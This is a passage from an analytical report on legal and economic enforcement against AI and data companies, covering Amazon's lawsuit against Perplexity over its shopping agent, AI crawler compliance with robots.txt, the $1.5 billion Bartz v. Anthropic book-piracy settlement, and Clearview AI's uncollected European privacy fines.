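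*Power Ventures* did not settle the question, because the judges assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook's computers and concentrated on whether it had permission. The precedent Perplexity preferred was not a perfect match either. It concerned BrandTotal, whose browser extension copied data that Facebook had already sent to users. The Assistant seems to do more, since it actively moves around Amazon's site.

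Smith also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. The argument that the Assistant might choose a worse price or product seemed abstract, and customers had chosen to use the Assistant. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's. The claim under California law failed for the same reason as the federal one.

The judges put several limits on the ruling:

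- They decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove access on the evidence so far. The lawsuit continues, and they did not rule on the other parts of the federal claim, including whether Perplexity had authorisation.
- A developer might control an agent in such a way that the developer does enter a website's servers. The judges left that possibility open.
- Perplexity might still be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law, which covers many kinds of wrongful harm.
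- Amazon can still regulate access to its store through the terms of service that its users accept.

The judges added that they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents and that the law would change as the technology did. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) also cautioned against treating the decision as general protection for AI agents, because website owners could still sue under contract, tort or intellectual property law.

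### Ignored notice or lawful competition

Amazon says Perplexity knew its agents were unwelcome and sent them in anyway. Perplexity had promised in 2024 to keep its agents out until the companies reached an agreement, but then launched Comet without telling Amazon. It declined to identify the Assistant, got past a block within a day, and made the browser free to the public three days after another complaint. Amazon's legal complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), compared this to a trespass committed with "code rather than a lockpick". Other website owners have accused Perplexity of crawling their pages against their wishes, so the dispute with Amazon may be part of a pattern.

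Perplexity and its supporters see Amazon as a dominant retailer using legal threats to stop a competitor. In a blog post called "Bullying is Not Innovation", Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to take away users' rights to sell more ads. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity's appeal brief also accused Amazon of trying to promote its own AI tools. Amazon did launch its own AI agents in 2025. According to PPC Land, research from September 2025 found that large British and American retailers generally welcomed AI agents, with Amazon as the main exception. Amazon may differ because its advertising business gives it more to lose.

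Some of Perplexity's supporters were more concerned about journalism and public-interest research than about shopping. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* describes a brief in which the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union raised the concern that Amazon's interpretation of the computer crime laws would discourage such work. The concern is plausible, because investigators sometimes use software to collect information from platforms whose operators would rather not be studied.

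These two views are compatible, because a company can ignore clear notice from a self-interested rival and still be within its rights. The court's opinion leaves little doubt that Perplexity received warnings, but the most damaging details, such as the broken promise of 2024, come from Amazon.

Perplexity's motives are hard to judge from its behaviour. It defended the Assistant publicly and in court, as companies that sincerely disagree with a rule tend to do. But a company confident of its rights had less need to let its agent look like an ordinary browser. Comet may have sent the same string as Chrome because the two share underlying software, but Perplexity kept the string after Amazon objected. Obeying an unfavourable ruling would have been better evidence of sincere disagreement, but Perplexity never had to do so because the injunction was suspended.

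### Warnings after the reversal

On 10 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that its own servers contradicted. That accusation could matter a good deal, because the judges had limited their decision to the evidence before them.

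A contract claim would not require Amazon to prove that Perplexity accessed its computers. Amazon's customers have accepted Conditions of Use that include terms for AI agents. But Amazon would probably have to show that Perplexity had also accepted those terms, or that Perplexity was responsible for customers who broke them. Amazon could sue those customers instead, but few retailers would want to sue their own customers.

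Amazon was meanwhile in a similar dispute with Meta, one of its business partners. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that can make purchases for its users. Amazon asked to be removed from Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of 20 September (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could not see passwords or payment methods. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which in Amazon's view should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

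Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a pop-up message saying that an unauthorised agent's continued access "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon was now warning the user as well as the developer. This fits the Ninth Circuit's earlier reasoning that the user is the one who accesses the store. The warning also has a firmer legal basis than the letter to Perplexity had, because customers have a contract with Amazon.

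Similar letters are now less threatening to developers. Before August 2026, the developer of an agent like the Assistant risked losing its authorisation through such a letter, as Power Ventures did when Facebook wrote to it. The developer can now reply that it never accesses the website and so needs no authorisation. Getting past a technical barrier is less risky for the same reason. The developer should therefore expect a lower chance of a penalty. To raise that chance again, a website owner will have to name a contract that the developer accepted or a harm that tort law recognises.

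How much protection a developer gets may depend on where its agent runs. *Power Ventures* remains a precedent for companies whose own computers enter a website. Comet runs on the user's computer, but according to TechSpot, Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. If Meta's machines contact Amazon's servers directly, Amazon could argue that Meta itself is accessing the store and lost any permission when Amazon asked it to stay out. Developers who want to ignore such requests now have a legal reason to build agents that run in the user's browser.

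Meta can afford a long lawsuit and might have refused anyway, so its refusal does not show that the ruling has already weakened Amazon's warnings. TechSpot reported that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Amazon can block agents without waiting for a judge, but its block on Comet lasted less than a day by its account. No court had yet ruled on the contract claims when Amazon turned to them in September.

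## Web crawlers, pirated books and the $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement

Amazon had engineers to block an AI agent and lawyers to sue its developer. Most owners of the websites from which AI companies collect text have neither, so they usually start with a request in robots.txt. If that fails, they can have their servers refuse the crawler's requests. Copyright owners can also claim damages after the copying is done. In August 2024, three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over pirated books, and the company eventually agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

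### What a robots.txt file asks for

Each rule in a robots.txt file names the crawler it applies to. A site owner who writes "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /" is asking OpenAI's training crawler to stay out of the whole site. GPTBot has to download the file, find the rule and follow it. If it ignores the rule, the server will still send it the pages.

Rules about AI crawlers became common in robots.txt files after OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) tracked these files on 40,455 popular websites. By October 2024, 12 to 14% of the most visited sites and 8 to 10% of the others disallowed at least one AI crawler entirely. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) found that the share of files disallowing GPTBot rose from 12.8% on 5 October 2026 to 21.5% on 30 November. The two checks covered slightly different numbers of sites, which may explain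 part of the rise.

Many people who object to AI crawling never ask crawlers to stay away. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* also surveyed 203 artists. Almost all wanted a way to keep AI crawlers off their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Squarespace, a web hosting company, lets customers add the rules with one button, but only 17% of the artists' sites it hosted had them.

A site that makes the request can also lose readers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), a study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton, estimated that news publishers lost about 7% of their traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers. One possible reason is that chatbots mention those publishers less often, so fewer people think of visiting them. A developer that ignores the request, by contrast, pays nothing unless somebody sues.

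### Telling a crawler from an agent

Whether a bot has disobeyed depends partly on what kind of bot it is. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for more than 20% of web domains, divides AI bots by purpose. According to Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, a training bot collects text to build a model, a search bot indexes pages to answer questions later, and an agent acts for a particular person, usually in real time. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training and OAI-SearchBot for search, while its ChatGPT-User bot may fetch an article when someone asks ChatGPT about a news story.

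A server can read the name a bot sends and check whether the request comes from an internet address that the bot's owner published. This works only for bots that identify themselves. Other software can use a well-known bot's name, and *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites research that traced some apparent disobedience to these impostors. An agent working inside a user's browser may look like an ordinary customer, as Comet did to Amazon.

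Some companies also use one bot for several purposes. Google's main crawler gathers pages for both its search engine and its AI products, so a site that blocks it may disappear from search results. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear), also published by Cloudflare, reports that mixed-purpose bots made more than 36% of crawler requests in June 2026.

OpenAI, Perplexity and Google argue that robots.txt need not apply when they fetch a page for a user rather than crawl it on their own schedule. OpenAI's documentation said that ChatGPT-User would obey the file until the company removed that statement in December 2025. Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey robots.txt, including the one that fetches pages for users (PPC Land, 2026).

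The argument has some force, since nobody expects a person's browser to check robots.txt. But even when a user starts the request, the publisher loses a reader if the chatbot's summary is good enough that the user never visits the site.

### How often AI bots obey

The best controlled evidence comes from an experiment in a later version of *Somesite I Used To Crawl*. Researchers set up two small websites, one asking all crawlers to stay out and the other listing AI bots by name, and recorded every visit from September 2024 to March 2025. They also asked chatbots to open the sites. The table combines the test results with figures from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access. TollBit's figures cover the sites it monitors and are taken from Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren't slowing web scraping* and PPC Land.

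| Bot | Test websites, 2024–25 | TollBit's monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot (OpenAI) | Obeyed | No separate figure |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Obeyed | No separate figure |
| Amazonbot, Applebot, Meta-ExternalAgent | Obeyed | No separate figure |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Obeyed when asked to open a page, but made one unexplained visit without checking the file | 42% of its scrapes in late 2025 were from sites that had disallowed it |
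| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Read the file and ignored it | Reached forbidden pages on nearly half the European sites that named it, early 2026 |
| Youbot (You.com) | Did not visit | Reached forbidden pages on nearly half the European sites that named it, early 2026 |
| 23 bots used by outside apps in ChatGPT's store | One obeyed, 20 never read the file | No separate figure |

In the experiment, the large companies' training crawlers mostly obeyed, with ByteDance an exception, and the small operators' assistants mostly didn't. Large companies have a reputation to protect and more money to lose in court. Crawlers also have little reason to disobey on a test site, because nobody needs its pages, whereas TollBit's customers are publishers whose articles are worth taking.

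TollBit's figures suggest that AI bots are ignoring robots.txt more often. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed the file in the second quarter of 2025, four times an earlier rate of about 3.3%. By the fourth quarter, according to Digiday, the rate was 30%. But more sites were adding rules, so a company that never changed its bots would still have committed more violations. The mix of traffic also changed between the second and fourth quarters. Training crawls fell by around 15%, while visits from bots that fetch current information for chatbots rose by around 33%. The owners of these fetching bots are the least likely to accept that robots.txt applies.

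TollBit counts any request for a forbidden page as a bypass, regardless of what the bot's owner has promised, and it sells a remedy for such bypasses. For the first half of 2026 it reported that about 15% of identified page-fetching bots in Europe had reached forbidden pages. This figure cannot be compared directly with the earlier 30%, which was a share of all AI scrapes. A low count also does not prove good behaviour. PPC Land points out that only 9% of European sites forbid Anthropic's page-fetching bot, so it has few rules to break.

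ChatGPT-User is the clearest case of a bot's behavior changing over time. It obeyed the test sites' rules in November 2024, when OpenAI still promised that it would. A year later it had the worst compliance record in TollBit's data, and OpenAI withdrew the promise that same quarter. OpenAI had stopped treating the rules as binding on that bot, although no law or court ruling had changed its obligations to those sites.

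### Refusing and charging

A site owner who does not want to rely on a bot's cooperation can configure the server to block it. The server checks each request against a list of unwanted bots and returns an error code instead of the page if it finds a match. In October 2024, according to *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, at least 14% of the 10,000 most popular websites blocked two of Anthropic's crawlers this way. Only 35 of those 1,433 sites had also warned the crawlers off by name in robots.txt.

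This makes it hard to say how a crawler would have reacted to a polite request at those sites. It also means counts of robots.txt rules miss many owners who object.

Blocking used to require some technical skill, but in July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking training crawlers by default for new domains. In September 2026 it extended the default to agents on pages with advertisements, but still allowed search bots. It also began treating crawlers that combine search with training, including Google's, as training crawlers. Site owners can change these settings.

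Cloudflare also threatens a penalty. Lee and Becker write that a bot that abuses a site's stated preferences will lose its "Verified" status, and with it access to many of the sites that Cloudflare protects. They call this "a deterrent with teeth". It gives website owners a shared record of violations, like the one the EPA keeps for polluting plants, which they lack individually. A developer that has little to fear from one blogger may care about losing access to a fifth of the web. But the penalty depends on Cloudflare recognising the bot and being willing to punish developers, many of which are its customers.

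Cloudflare's pay per crawl scheme let site owners admit a crawler for free, refuse it, or charge it a fixed price per page. A crawler that had not agreed to pay received the code "402 Payment Required" along with the price. According to The Next Web (2026), Cloudflare changed the scheme in July 2026 to "Pay Per Use", which pays publishers when their work contributes to an AI answer. One of the first partners was You.com, whose bot had been reaching forbidden pages on nearly half the European sites that named it.

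### Whether blocking reduces copying

Blocks turned away a larger share of AI bot requests in late 2026 than at the start of the year. SEOmator, using Cloudflare's data, found that the share receiving a "forbidden" code rose from 5.9% in January to 17.3% in October, then fell to 13.0% in November.

It is less clear whether blocks discourage bots from trying. Cloudflare reported in *The crawl-to-click gap* that AI and search crawling was 24% higher in June 2025 than a year earlier, but only 4% higher in July, when default blocking began. The timing is probably a coincidence, because Cloudflare calculated the growth for a fixed group of existing customers, while the new default applied only to new domains. The slowdown also followed an unusual surge in the spring.

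Later figures point the other way. Training accounted for 52% of the crawler requests that Cloudflare could classify in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025, and TollBit recorded 20% more AI scraping in the fourth quarter of 2025 than in the third. These figures do not show that blocking failed either. A blocked crawler still makes a request, so requests can rise while the amount of copied text falls. A better test would compare how many pages bots obtained from similar sites with and without blocks.

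Blocking may also lead some developers to buy text from scraping companies instead of sending their own bots. A report described in Digiday's *New data shows publishers face growing AI bot, third-party scraper activity* identified 21 such sellers and more than 70 buyers, including Apple, IBM and Salesforce. The buyer's name never appears in the website's records, so a publisher that wants to complain may not know whom to write to.

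Frederick Jahn, whose company helps publishers detect hidden scrapers, estimates that hidden scrapers make up roughly a quarter of traffic on major news sites, about as much as bots that identify themselves (Digiday's *Declared 'good bots,' mixed-use crawlers, gray scrapers*). Jahn has a commercial interest in a high estimate, and his estimate cannot show whether hidden scraping grew because of blocking. But blocking does the most harm to companies that identify their bots honestly, and they have less reason to keep doing so if they lose access while their rivals keep it.

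Even an imperfect barrier can help a publisher if it makes scraping more expensive than a licence. Weiss and colleagues say blocking gives publishers "leverage", and count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. But many of the best-known deals came before Cloudflare changed its defaults. OpenAI had already signed agreements with Condé Nast, Vox Media and others by October 2024, and some of these publishers then removed GPTBot from their robots.txt files. Blocking may have raised the price of later deals, but Weiss and colleagues give no prices to show this.

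### The split ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

A crawler that copies an open web page takes material its owner has made public, but Anthropic downloaded more than seven million files from LibGen and PiLiMi, two online collections of pirated books. Andrea Bartz, a thriller writer, sued Anthropic in San Francisco with Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate websites (Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026)). He considered the training fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, because it used the books for a very different purpose from reading them. Anthropic had also bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages,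 and Alsup accepted this too. He did not accept downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library, because that replaced buying the books.

The same book could therefore be lawful or unlawful to use depending on where the copy came from. This left the authors with no claim over the training itself, which many of them objected to most. But they had a strong claim over the downloads, and American copyright law sets damages for each infringed work.

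### How damages multiply across a class

Copyright owners who sue in the United States can ask for statutory damages, which a court sets within limits fixed by law, instead of proving what they lost. This matters because an author whose book Anthropic pirated instead of buying may have lost only a few dollars in royalties. Even so, suing a large company over a single book makes little sense, because the maximum award is $150,000 and a trial would probably cost more.

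A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In July 2025 Alsup allowed the three authors to represent the owners of books in the pirated collections. To qualify, a book needed a standard product number, and its owner had to have registered it with the Copyright Office within set time limits. The final list contained 482,460 works, and any amount a jury awarded per book would be multiplied by that number.

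| Amount per book | What it is | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum if the copier had no reason to know it was infringing | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109 | The settlement, before fees | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic asked an appeals court to overturn the class certification, but agreed to settle in August 2025, before the court had ruled. The size of the possible damages may explain why. Under Gary Becker's formula, a certain payment of $1.5 billion has the same expected cost as a 2.1% chance of paying $72.4 billion or a 10.4% chance of paying $14.5 billion. A company that could not survive the worst result would have paid even more to avoid it.

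The authors also had reasons to settle, since they might have lost at trial or had the class broken up on appeal. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) also warns that a multi-billion-dollar verdict could have raised a constitutional problem, because courts have questioned whether enormous statutory awards to large classes violate a defendant's right to due process. Multiplying statutory damages across a large class makes the threat more frightening to defendants, but it may also make judges reluctant to impose the full amount.

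### The terms, and what they cost Anthropic

Anthropic agreed to pay in four instalments, according to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*: $300 million in October 2025, $300 million after final approval, $450 million in September 2026 and $450 million in September 2027. The company gets no money back if some owners fail to claim their share. It must also destroy the pirated copies of the class's books.

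In return, the owners gave up their claims over the downloading and copying of those books before 25 August 2025. They did not grant a licence, and they kept the right to sue over anything Anthropic did later and over text that its models produce. Anthropic keeps its models. Some authors asked for the models to be deleted, but Anthropic told the court that it had not trained any commercially released model on the pirated collections. If that is right, deleting the models would not have undone the infringement.

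Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By then, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works, an exceptionally high rate for a class action. The judge cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to $101.6 million, which left about $3,127 for each claimed book, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Authors whose publishing contracts are still in force normally split this equally with the publisher. The first payments, of $2,203.56 per book, went out in the week of 23 November, according to *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026).

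A few days before the settlement became public in September 2025, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, and that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year. The settlement was therefore about 0.8% of the company's value but up to 30% of a year's revenue at that rate. Both percentages are higher than the averages for the repeat offenders in Lund and Sarin's study.

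The two percentages are so far apart because investors were valuing Anthropic for profits they expected years later. The settlement was large compared with Anthropic's revenue, and it used cash that the company could otherwise have spent on computing power. But it hardly threatened the company's future, since one round of fundraising brought in more than eight times as much.

### What changed afterwards

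Anthropic made its most important change before the lawsuit that led to the settlement. According to Alsup's ruling, the company had grown wary, for legal reasons, of training on pirated books. In February 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project, and it later bought millions of printed books, many second-hand. Authors had been suing other AI developers since 2023, so the risk of a lawsuit may have been enough to change how Anthropic obtained new books.

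That risk was not enough to make Anthropic give up its pirated files. It kept them after finding another source, and only the settlement required it to destroy them. This is fairly direct evidence that the lawsuit changed something, although a company gives up little by destroying files it no longer needs.

Evidence about other developers is weaker, partly because a company that stops using pirated books has no reason to announce it. Licensing has grown, but it began before the settlement, and publishers can put pressure on developers in several ways. In July 2026, for example, France's competition regulator ordered Meta to negotiate with news publishers over copyright payments, according to Digiday. That order was based on complaints about Meta's market power and was unrelated to the California case over pirated books.

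The ruling may even have made licences for books less attractive. If a developer can lawfully train on any book it has bought, it can buy a used copy for a few dollars, none of which goes to the author or publisher. A company that learned from Anthropic's experience might therefore stop downloading pirated books but still pay authors no more than before. However, Alsup's view of training does not bind other courts, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could rule on it.

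About 100 authors and publishers who had left the class then filed their own lawsuits, Writer Beware reported. Owners had withdrawn 1,802 works by the deadline, and the maximum statutory damages for those works would total $270 million. These plaintiffs evidently think they can get more than $3,000 a book, and if they do, other owners will have a reason to leave the next class.

The settlement may also have made similar cases easier to bring. The lawyers for the class worked out how to match pirated files with copyright registrations, and the judge awarded them 3.75 times their normal hourly rates. That fee gives law firms good reason to search for other developers that used the same collections. In Becker's terms, this raises the probability that companies outside the case will have to pay.

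### A price for the past or a deterrent

Many authors thought the settlement was too lenient, and several objected in court that $3,000 was far too little when the law allows $150,000. On this view, Anthropic obtained a library when it was young and short of time, used it to help build a company that investors valued at $183 billion, and later paid 0.8% of that. A rival that had waited to buy every book would have avoided the bill but might have fallen behind. The judge answered that the objectors had not realistically weighed the risks of a trial. Those risks are a good reason for the authors to accept the money, but they don't show whether the sum was large enough to deter.

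Lieff Cabraser, whose lawyers negotiated the settlement, however, presented it as a landmark in *Historic Anthropic Copyright Settlement Receives Final Approval*. It is the largest known copyright recovery in American history. The argument that it will deter piracy rests on comparing the payment with what a developer gains from piracy, rather than with Anthropic's value.

If buying and scanning a book costs $20, seven million books would cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. A developer choosing between pirated and purchased copies should buy if it puts the chance of a similar bill above about 9%. After *Bartz*, few lawyers would put the chance lower than that for a company caught with the same files. The calculation changes if piracy also gains the developer a year on its competitors, because that lead could be worth billions.

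The parents in the day-care experiment learned from a small fine that lateness would cost them little. Developers cannot draw quite the same lesson from Anthropic's payment, because it covers only past copying. A company that did the same thing again would face a new claim, and a jury could still award far more than $3,000 a book. But developers' lawyers now have a figure to budget for, where before they had only a range from $200 to $150,000.

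Damages on this scale deter piracy best where owners have registered their works and developers can buy lawful copies cheaply. Much of the web meets neither condition. Many site owners never register their pages, so they could not have joined a class like this one, and a developer whose crawler copies an open page has no pirated file that a court could order destroyed. Those owners would first have to persuade a court that the copying itself was unlawful, and Alsup's reasoning on that question favours the developers.

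## Clearview AI and fines that are hard to collect

Anthropic settled with the authors partly because an American court could have made it pay much more. European privacy regulators have no comparable way to make Clearview AI pay. Clearview is a New York company that lets police identify people from photographs of their faces. According to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint from Austrian NGO over EU data collection*, authorities in France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK have fined it roughly €100 million in total. Clearview does not appear to have paid any of this, but it did stop selling to private businesses after people sued it in Illinois.

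### A search engine for faces

Clearview's crawlers copy photographs of people from public websites, including social media. According to *In re Clearview AI* (2026), an opinion by the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, on lawsuits against the company, Clearview's software turns each face into a "facial vector", a set of numbers describing the face's geometry. A police officer can upload a picture of an unknown person and get back other photographs of that person, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's name, and sometimes their friends, religion or politics.

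In January 2020 The New York Times published an investigation of Clearview AI, which few people had heard of. Twitter, Google and Facebook soon sent the company cease-and-desist letters over its copying of photographs from their sites. Hoan Ton-That, one of the founders, answered that Clearview had a constitutional right to collect public information. Clearview kept copying photographs, and the platforms did not sue.

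Clearview's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in security footage. According to the Seventh Circuit, it now sells only to American federal and state agencies and their contractors. One of these agencies, the Bureau of Indian Affairs, sought six accounts for missing-person investigations in 2026. Kimery (2026) reported in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the bureau had already been using the service for months. The trial judge in the American lawsuits worried about excessive surveillance and racial inequity, but noted that the database had also helped to solve crimes and clear wrongly accused people.

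### Orders from six countries

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, normally gives a company one lead regulator, in the country of its main European office. Clearview has no European office, so each national regulator could act separately. Britain kept its own version of the law after leaving the EU.

| Date | Authority | Fine | Main demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Garante, Italy | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete Italians' data | No reported payment |
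| May 2022 | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), UK | £7.5 million | Stop collecting, delete UK residents' data | Clearview appealed; the case continues |
| July 2022 | Data Protection Authority, Greece | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete Greeks' data | No reported payment |
| October 2022 | CNIL, France | €20 million | Stop collecting without a legal basis, delete data within two months | Clearview sent no proof of compliance |
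| April 2023 | CNIL, France | €5.2 million | Pay for missing the deadline | No reported payment |
| May 2023 | Data Protection Authority, Austria | None | Erase one complainant's data, name an EU representative | No reported compliance |
| September 2024 | Data Protection Authority, Netherlands | €30.5 million | Stop the violations or pay up to €5.1 million more | Clearview did not object in time to appeal |

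The CNIL escalated much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. In November 2021 it sent Clearview a formal notice, without a fine, that gave the company two months to stop. Clearview did not answer, so the CNIL fined it €20 million and threatened a further €100,000 for each day past a new deadline, according to IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*. Clearview again sent no proof that it had complied, according to *Facial recognition*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU privacy regulators. The CNIL then charged it for 52 days of delay. The law firm Willkie (2023) wrote that Clearview had not paid the original fine either.

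Notebookcheck's *Criminal charges filed against AI companies* (2025) reported that Clearview had not paid "a single cent" by October 2025. Notebookcheck is a technology site, not an official source, but no regulator has announced a payment. The campaign group noyb, which filed complaints against Clearview in 2021, also accuses the company of ignoring the fines and bans.

The growth of Clearview's database suggests that the orders did not slow its collection of photographs much. Public Citizen's *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* summarises the American plaintiffs' complaint, which said the company had more than three billion photographs. The total was over 30 billion by May 2023, according to EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023), and over 60 billion by October 2025, according to noyb. These figures come mostly from the company's own claims, and because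 they are worldwide, they cannot show how many of the newer photographs are of Europeans.

### Why nobody has collected

When a company doesn't pay a fine, the regulator would usually try to seize its bank accounts or property, but Clearview has no known assets in Europe. It says it has no office or customers in the EU and does nothing there that would bring it under the GDPR. The regulators disagree because the law also covers foreign companies whose use of personal data is related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU. Such companies must name a representative in Europe, as Austria ordered Clearview to do. A representative would give regulators an address to write to, but not necessarily any assets to seize.

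A European regulator would need an American court's help to collect a fine from assets in New York. Since the early nineteenth century, American courts have refused to enforce other countries' penal laws, and New York's statute on foreign money judgments excludes fines and other penalties. No treaty provides for enforcing such fines. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments covers only civil and commercial matters and excludes privacy.

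Europeans who won compensation from Clearview in their own courts might find it easier to collect than regulators do, because damages are not a fine. An American judge would still ask whether the European court had jurisdiction over a company with no presence in Europe, so Clearview's strongest argument against the fines would also help it against private claims.

### The British appeal

Clearview has made that argument most fully in Britain. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no power to fine it. The judges accepted that Clearview's work was related to its customers' monitoring of people's behaviour, but those customers were foreign governments, whose activities fall outside the GDPR. Slaughter and May's *Clearview AI* explains that the judges extended this exclusion to Clearview's work for them.

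The Upper Tribunal reversed the decision in October 2025. It held that working for foreign police does not exempt a private company from British data protection law, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). In December it let Clearview appeal to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026.

As Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes the appeal, it raises three questions:

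1. Does Clearview itself monitor people's behaviour?
2. If it doesn't, is its work related to the monitoring that its customers do?
3. If so, is that work exempt because the customers are foreign states?

The company loses if the answer to the first question is yes. If the answer is no, it can still win on either of the others. Rijo cautions that this account of Clearview's case comes from Privacy International, a charity that intervened in support of the ICO.

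No judgment had appeared by early December 2026. Even if the ICO wins, the case goes back to the lower tribunal, which has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether £7.5 million was the right amount. If the tribunal confirmed the fine in 2028, that would be six years after the ICO imposed it. At the 20% discount rate used earlier, £7.5 million due in six years is equivalent to about £2.5 million due immediately, even if the company is certain to pay.

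The British case also suggests that Clearview does not always simply defy the law. It argued its objection in court, as a company that sincerely disagrees with a rule would, and the objection was at least respectable, since Clearview won the first round. In the Netherlands it did not even file an objection to a larger fine, which looks more like a judgement that it could safely ignore the fine.

### What an uncollectable fine is worth

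If the regulator would collect a fine five years after imposing it, the company, using the same 20% discount rate, divides the fine by about 2.49 and multiplies the result by the chance that the regulator ever collects.

| Chance of collection | €20 million fine | €100 million fine | €1 billion fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | €4.0 million | €20.1 million | €200.9 million |
| 10% | €0.8 million | €4.0 million | €40.2 million |
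| 1% | €80,000 | €402,000 | €4.0 million |
| 0% | €0 | €0 | €0 |

A €1 billion fine with a 1% chance of collection has the same expected cost as a €20 million fine with a 50% chance. Regulators could not impose the larger fine on Clearview anyway, because the GDPR caps fines at €20 million or 4% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. The 4% limit exceeds €20 million only for companies with yearly revenue above €500 million.

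More fines add little if every regulator faces the same obstacle to collecting them. The regulators would all need the same help from an American court, so their chances of collecting are not independent. If they were, five regulators with a 1% chance each would have about a 5% chance that at least one succeeded.

The formula covers only cash. Defying European regulators also makes it harder for Clearview to sell to European police, and its executives may hesitate to visit Europe. The Italian regulator had much more influence over OpenAI in 2023 than over Clearview because OpenAI could lose ChatGPT's Italian users.

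### The threat that worked in Illinois

Facebook settled a face recognition lawsuit under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act for $650 million. According to the Seventh Circuit, people who sue under the Act can ask for an injunction and $1,000 per violation if the company was careless, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under the Act in May 2020. Earlier that month, Clearview had told a court in another Illinois case that it was ending its contracts with private companies.

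In a May 2022 settlement, Clearview accepted a permanent injunction against giving private parties access to its database, except in compliance with the Illinois law. It also agreed to let Illinois residents opt out of searches. Clearview seems to have complied with this settlement, unlike the European orders. It has since extended the opt-out to other states, or stopped doing business in them, when new privacy laws required it.

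Clearview probably obeyed in Illinois because a judge there can hold it in contempt, and courts in New York will enforce an Illinois judgment. It also had less to lose, since obeying in Illinois meant giving up some customers, while European regulators wanted it to stop collecting the photographs that make its product useful. The clarity of the rules is a less convincing explanation, because the CNIL's order to stop collecting and delete data within two months was also clear.

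The potential damages were also frightening. The Seventh Circuit cites an estimate that Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024. At $1,000 each, damages for 225,000 people would have equaled the company's entire value, and Illinois has more than 12 million residents. In April 2026 the same court ruled that a 2024 amendment limiting each person to a single recovery also covers pending cases, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). The ruling prevents damages from multiplying each time a company scans the same face, but Clearview would still be exposed to far more than it could pay.

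### A settlement paid in shares

A company that cannot pay is hard to deter with larger damages, as Coffee's "deterrence trap" predicts. In 2022, the plaintiffs in eleven other lawsuits against Clearview, which a federal court in Illinois handled together, wanted a large cash payment that Clearview could not afford. The mediator, a retired judge, later said that the company could not pay a judgment "in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions of dollars". So even if a French fine of €20 million had been enforceable in New York, it might have been difficult to collect in full.

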